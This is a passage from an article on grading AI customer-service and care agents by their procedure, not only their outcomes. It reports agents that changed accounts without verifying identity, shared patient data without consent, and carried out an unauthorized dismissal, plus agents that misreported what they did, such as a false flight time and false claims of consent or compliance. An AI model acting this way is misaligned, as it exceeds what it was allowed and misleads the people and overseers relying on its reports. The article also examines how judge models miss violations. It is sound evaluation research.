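| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
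| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The gate also changed a ranking on the retail tasks, where Mistral-Large-3 was ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking on the ordinary score but behind it on the gated score.

A path check that examines only tool calls would miss many of these violations. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged, and just over half of the errors they list are false statements about the policy or the data. In one run, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flight but told the passenger that it left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 11 p.m.

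### Rules extracted from the prompt

Someone still has to write down the rules that a judge applies. Researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research built a tool, AgentPex, that does this automatically. As *Willful Disobedience* explains, a language model reads the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's task, and extracts six kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | What it covers | Example from an airline agent |
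|---|---|---|
| Output | What the agent writes | Give no subjective recommendations |
| Transition | The order and combination of steps | Do not write to the user and call a tool in the same message |
| Forbidden edge | Two tool calls that must not follow each other | Do not cancel a reservation straight after sending a certificate |
| Argument | The values a tool may receive | Use only payment methods in the customer's profile |
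| Predicted plan | The calls this request should need | Read all seven reservations, then cancel two |
| Predicted final state | The data at the end | Two reservations cancelled and refunded |

For one airline run, AgentPex extracted 68 output rules and 36 transition rules. Judge models then score the trace from 0 to 100 on each kind of rule, and one more judge checks whether the arguments have a source in the conversation. AgentPex combines the scores $S_i$ with weights $w_i$:

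$$S = \min\left(\min_{c \in C} S_c,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the set of critical scores, so the total cannot exceed the lowest of them. The output and plan scores are critical and have a weight of 3. The transition and argument scores have a weight of 2. The final-state score normally has a weight of 1 but becomes critical if the agent got the outcome wrong.

Suppose run B scores 0 for transitions, 60 for the plan, and 100 for output, arguments and final state. The weighted average is $780/11$, or about 71, but the plan score caps the total at 60. If the predicted plan had left out the rules check, the plan score would be 100 and the total would rise to 82. The cap therefore limits the total when the plan or output is bad, but an agent can break an ordering rule completely and still get a high score.

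The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 runs of τ²-bench by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In this set, 58 of Claude's runs had perfect scores, but 48 of those (83%) were flawed.

In one of the 48, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to find and cancel duplicates, and it cancelled the right two. AgentPex gave the run 85. It flagged four slightly subjective or overly polite phrases, such as the comment that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and four messages that combined text with a tool call. It also marked the agent down for not reading the reservations again afterwards. Rereading them is sensible, but the requirement came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted and that the agent was never given.

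### How serious are the violations?

Many of the violations behind the 83% figure were minor. In Claude's runs, 449 of the 723 violations were for combining text with a tool call. The airline's instructions forbid this, but it does no harm to a customer to read "I'll cancel those now" while the cancellation runs. In another 11 cases, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of calling the calculator, as in "$248 + $259 = $507", which is correct. *Willful Disobedience* does not report how many of the 48 runs would still contain a violation if such minor ones were excluded.

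o4-mini committed a far more serious violation. Seven times, it changed a customer's account without first verifying who the customer was, which neither of the other models did. Yet it had the highest average transition score of the three (80.6, against 59.2 for Claude) and the highest overall score. A shop that chose its model by either average would have picked the one that let strangers into accounts.

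The gate in *Beyond Task Completion* has a similar problem because it gives every violation the same weight. The paper acknowledges this and suggests weighting violations by risk. Two of its GPT-5 runs show how much violations can differ. In the first, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred the customer to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The colleague might well have paid compensation that the airline did not owe.

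In the other run, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline does not refund. The agent correctly refused and found an alternative flight for $186. The customer agreed to book it, but the same message contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent never got a turn to book it. The judge recorded the booking as a confirmed action that the agent had not carried out. If the agent had booked the flight, τ-bench would have failed the run, because the task's author expected no change to the database. The agent made one real mistake, which was trying to transfer the customer to a human after the customer had refused. The gate scores both this run and the Gold member run 0.

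Benchmark faults like these affected only a few of the 131 runs, so they do not account for the overall result. But the 27–78% is best read as the share of successes in which the judge recognized any flaw, and the share with a dangerous flaw must be smaller.

A team can weight violations by the harm they cause, as *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) does in a benchmark for regulated work, but a good record elsewhere can still offset one dangerous act. The shop would do better to fail a run for any of the three violations that block a release, and to count the rest separately. This also keeps the reports readable. The AgentPex paper warns that developers will start ignoring a tool that reports every stylistic slip next to a security breach. It adds that one message can break both an output rule and a transition rule, which penalizes the agent twice for a single mistake.

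### Do newer agents still break procedures?

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models, some released as late as August 2026. The agents had to arrange care for patients, for example by finding out who pays for a walker and then ordering it. The 47 simulated cases are based on real ones that professional patient advocates reviewed. As each action happens, code checks whether the agent has permission and evidence for it. A language model translates the agent's messages into actions, so model error can still affect the grading.

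Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a rule in 254 of those (28%). Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate, at 81.6%, but 36% of its completed runs broke a rule, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Kimi K3 ranked fourth by outcomes alone but tied for seventh once the rules counted.

Most of these violations were serious. Of all permission failures, 82% involved patient consent, and in the largest group, agents exchanged patients' information without it. In one run, a patient allowed Claude Opus 5 to contact his primary care office. The agent then booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and wrote that he had consented to this.

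Completed runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that did not, so the agents do not seem to have been breaking rules to save effort. When a model missed a permission in one run of a case, it usually missed one in another run of the same case. A team that checks for these faults could therefore find many of them with a few repeated runs.

How often agents break procedure varies greatly with the task. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 broke a process or protection requirement in 2 of 50 runs. In *BABA-Bench*, it completed the case by an invalid route in 29% of all its runs. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that 17.5% of a basic agent's 160 runs on τ²-bench's telecom tasks both succeeded and passed every procedural check. That figure rose to 56.2% when the PolicyGuide system guided the agent through the workflow. The shop can't learn from any published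 rate how often its own agent skips the rules check.

In a particularly harmful case from *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a company's handbook allowed staff to begin an involuntary dismissal only with written authorization from one of two named people. A vice president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email. In every trial the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 revoked the employee's access, requested their final pay and announced the departure to colleagues. Nearly all failed runs in the benchmark ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook.

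### Calls that could not run

A narrower kind of path check needs neither a judge nor a written policy. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether each tool call could run at the moment the agent made it. A call fails this check if the tool is unavailable, an argument has the wrong form, or the call refers to something that does not exist. In the paper's example, an agent tries to delete a contact using a phone number, but the tool needs the contact's stored identifier. The tool rejects the call, so the agent looks up the identifier and tries again. The final state is correct, but the first call was invalid.

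Let $q$ be the share of runs in which every call could run, $s$ the success rate of those runs, and $r$ the success rate of the others. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = qs + (1-q)r$$

On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, a GPT-5.4 agent that followed an unchecked plan succeeded in 94% of 200 tasks, but in 53% of the tasks it made at least one invalid call, meaning one that could not run. It still succeeded in 88% of those tasks, and in all of the others, so about half of its successes included an invalid call. When a model checked the plan first, the share of tasks without an invalid call rose from 47% to 94%, but the success rate stayed the same.

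The pattern was very different on the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, the latest version of τ-bench. With GPT-5.4, every call was executable in 93% to 95% of runs, but only 43% to 51% of runs succeeded. Most failed runs therefore contained only executable calls. Checking the plan first had no clear benefit on these tasks.

An invalid call is usually less harmful than a forbidden one, because the tool rejects it and the state doesn't change. Run B would get a perfect score on this measure, since its refund call was valid and nothing blocked it. Rezaeian and colleagues caution that a run can be wrong or unsafe even if all its calls work. Their measure helps find agents that rely on trial and error, which wastes time and becomes risky when a tool accepts a bad guess.

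### Precision and recall

Precision and recall can measure a check as well as a path. A check's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of real violations that it flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of violations the check flags, $FP$ the number of false alarms, and $FN$ the number of violations it misses.

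Both studies of corrupt success found high precision. In *Beyond Task Completion*, people confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen judgments (89.3%) and 124 of the 131 flagged airline successes (about 95%). In *Willful Disobedience*, people checked 13 violations reported by AgentPex's output judge and found all of them correct. Because the sample was so small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

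Reviewing a judge's flags reveals almost nothing about its recall, because reviewers never see the violations it missed. Suppose a judge flags 100 of the shop's 1,000 runs and reviewers confirm 90, so precision is 90%. Recall is also 90% if the other 900 runs contain 10 violations, but only 30% if they contain 210, and the reviewers see the same 100 flags either way.

To estimate recall, the shop has to read some of the runs that the judge passed. If a random sample of 100 of those 900 runs contains five violations, the judge has probably missed about 45, and recall is roughly $90/(90+45)$, or 67%. The shop can also plant known violations, for example by removing the rules check from recorded runs, and count how many the judge finds. Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, though.

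Without such a test, comparisons between models can mislead. In *Beyond Task Completion*, GPT-5 judged its own runs and those of the other two models, and found the fewest violations in its own. This may be accurate, since GPT-5 was also the strongest agent by the ordinary score. But if it missed more violations in its own runs than in the others', its precision as a judge would be just as high.

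In *Willful Disobedience*, treating an output score below 65 as a warning flagged 48% of the runs that had failed τ²-bench. The AUC was 0.68, which means that a randomly chosen failed run scored lower than a randomly chosen successful one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is therefore a poor substitute for checking the result. However, the 48% doesn't measure how many rule violations the output judge missed, because the judge looks for broken rules about what the agent writes, and a run can fail the task without breaking any.

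The judge can also miss a violation because it was never given the rule. The researchers took ten passages from the agents' instructions and found nine of them among the extracted rules. The missing one concerned only formatting, but ten passages are too few to rule out more important gaps.

### What judges miss

Measuring missed violations properly requires people to label runs without seeing the judge's verdict. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a colleague labeled 120 of 2,160 airline and retail runs on τ²-bench this way. Among other things, they decided whether the agent was right to change the data or leave it alone. They found 53 runs with a wrong decision, including 11 in which the agent made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a reservation against policy. They found no fault at all in 55 runs.

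| Grader | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Faultless runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, with or without the policy | 6–9 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 51 | 11 | 40 |
| Simple rule in code | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| τ²-bench's own score | 40 | 11 | 9 |

The small judge passed almost every run, even when given the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol missed six of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy. With it, the model caught all 11 but also marked 40 of the 55 faultless runs as failures, so a team using it would spend much of its time on false alarms.

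The simple rule checks whether the agent made a change against whether the task called for one. It did well, but it scored perfectly on forbidden changes because Im defined them as changes in tasks that called for none. It caught fewer than half of all the wrong decisions, mostly because it doesn't check whether a change is correct. For example, it would pass an $80 refund for the $30 mug. Someone also has to specify in advance whether each request should lead to a change.

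Asking a judge twice does not reveal these errors. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict on 98.2% of runs when it judged them again, but agreed with τ²-bench's score on only 56.2%. A majority vote over several answers from the same judge, which some testing tools offer, would mostly repeat its mistakes.

The human labels are uncertain too. The two annotators agreed on whether a run complied with the policy in 65% of cases, and in 74% after they had settled on a common criterion. Corrected for chance, the second figure is 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their criterion counted a run as compliant if its final state was compliant, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's 40 apparent false alarms may therefore be real breaches of procedure. A shop can avoid much of this ambiguity with narrower rules, since people will rarely disagree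 about whether `check_refund_rules` came before `issue_refund`.

Judges also make mistakes when they lack the evidence they need. Im tested a safeguard in which a model had to approve each change before the agent made it, but the model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the model could not confirm that the order was still pending and rejected a legitimate change five times. The safeguard then ended the run.

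### Comparing two versions with one judge

A team might hope that a judge's errors cancel out when it compares two versions of an agent. They do if the judge makes the same errors on both. If a version truly succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs, and the judge passes a share $a$ of good runs and a share $b$ of bad ones, the success rate that the judge reports is

$$ap + b(1-p)$$

Suppose both versions succeed in 90% of runs and the judge passes 95% of the successful runs. Suppose it also passes 20% of the old version's failed runs but 60% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes more convincing messages. The judge's overall pass rate will then be 87.5% for the old version and 91.5% for the new one, a gap of four percentage points even though both versions succeed equally often.

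Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that judges of coding agents accepted a larger share of failed patches when the agent that wrote them was more capable. On τ-bench, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalized a procedural habit that the benchmark's score ignores. The penalty may have been justified if the habit broke a real rule, but a team that wanted to know which agent completed more tasks would have chosen the wrong one. Correcting the judge with error rates from the previous agent version raised the average error in the coding comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li recommends checking a sample of current runs from both versions against reliable labels.

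### What the checks cost

AgentPex makes about nine model calls per trace, which together cost $0.019 and take 139 seconds. The shop's release test runs 435 requests on each of two versions, for a total of 870 runs. Grading them all would cost about $17 and take 34 hours one at a time, or under an hour 40 at a time. Extracting the rules costs extra, but the shop has to do it only when it changes the agent's instructions.

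A cheaper judge, GPT-4.1 mini with the full policy, cost Im $5.10 for all 2,160 runs, about a quarter of a cent per run, but it caught none of the 11 forbidden changes. At these prices, model fees matter much less than the time people spend confirming flags and reading a sample of the runs that passed.
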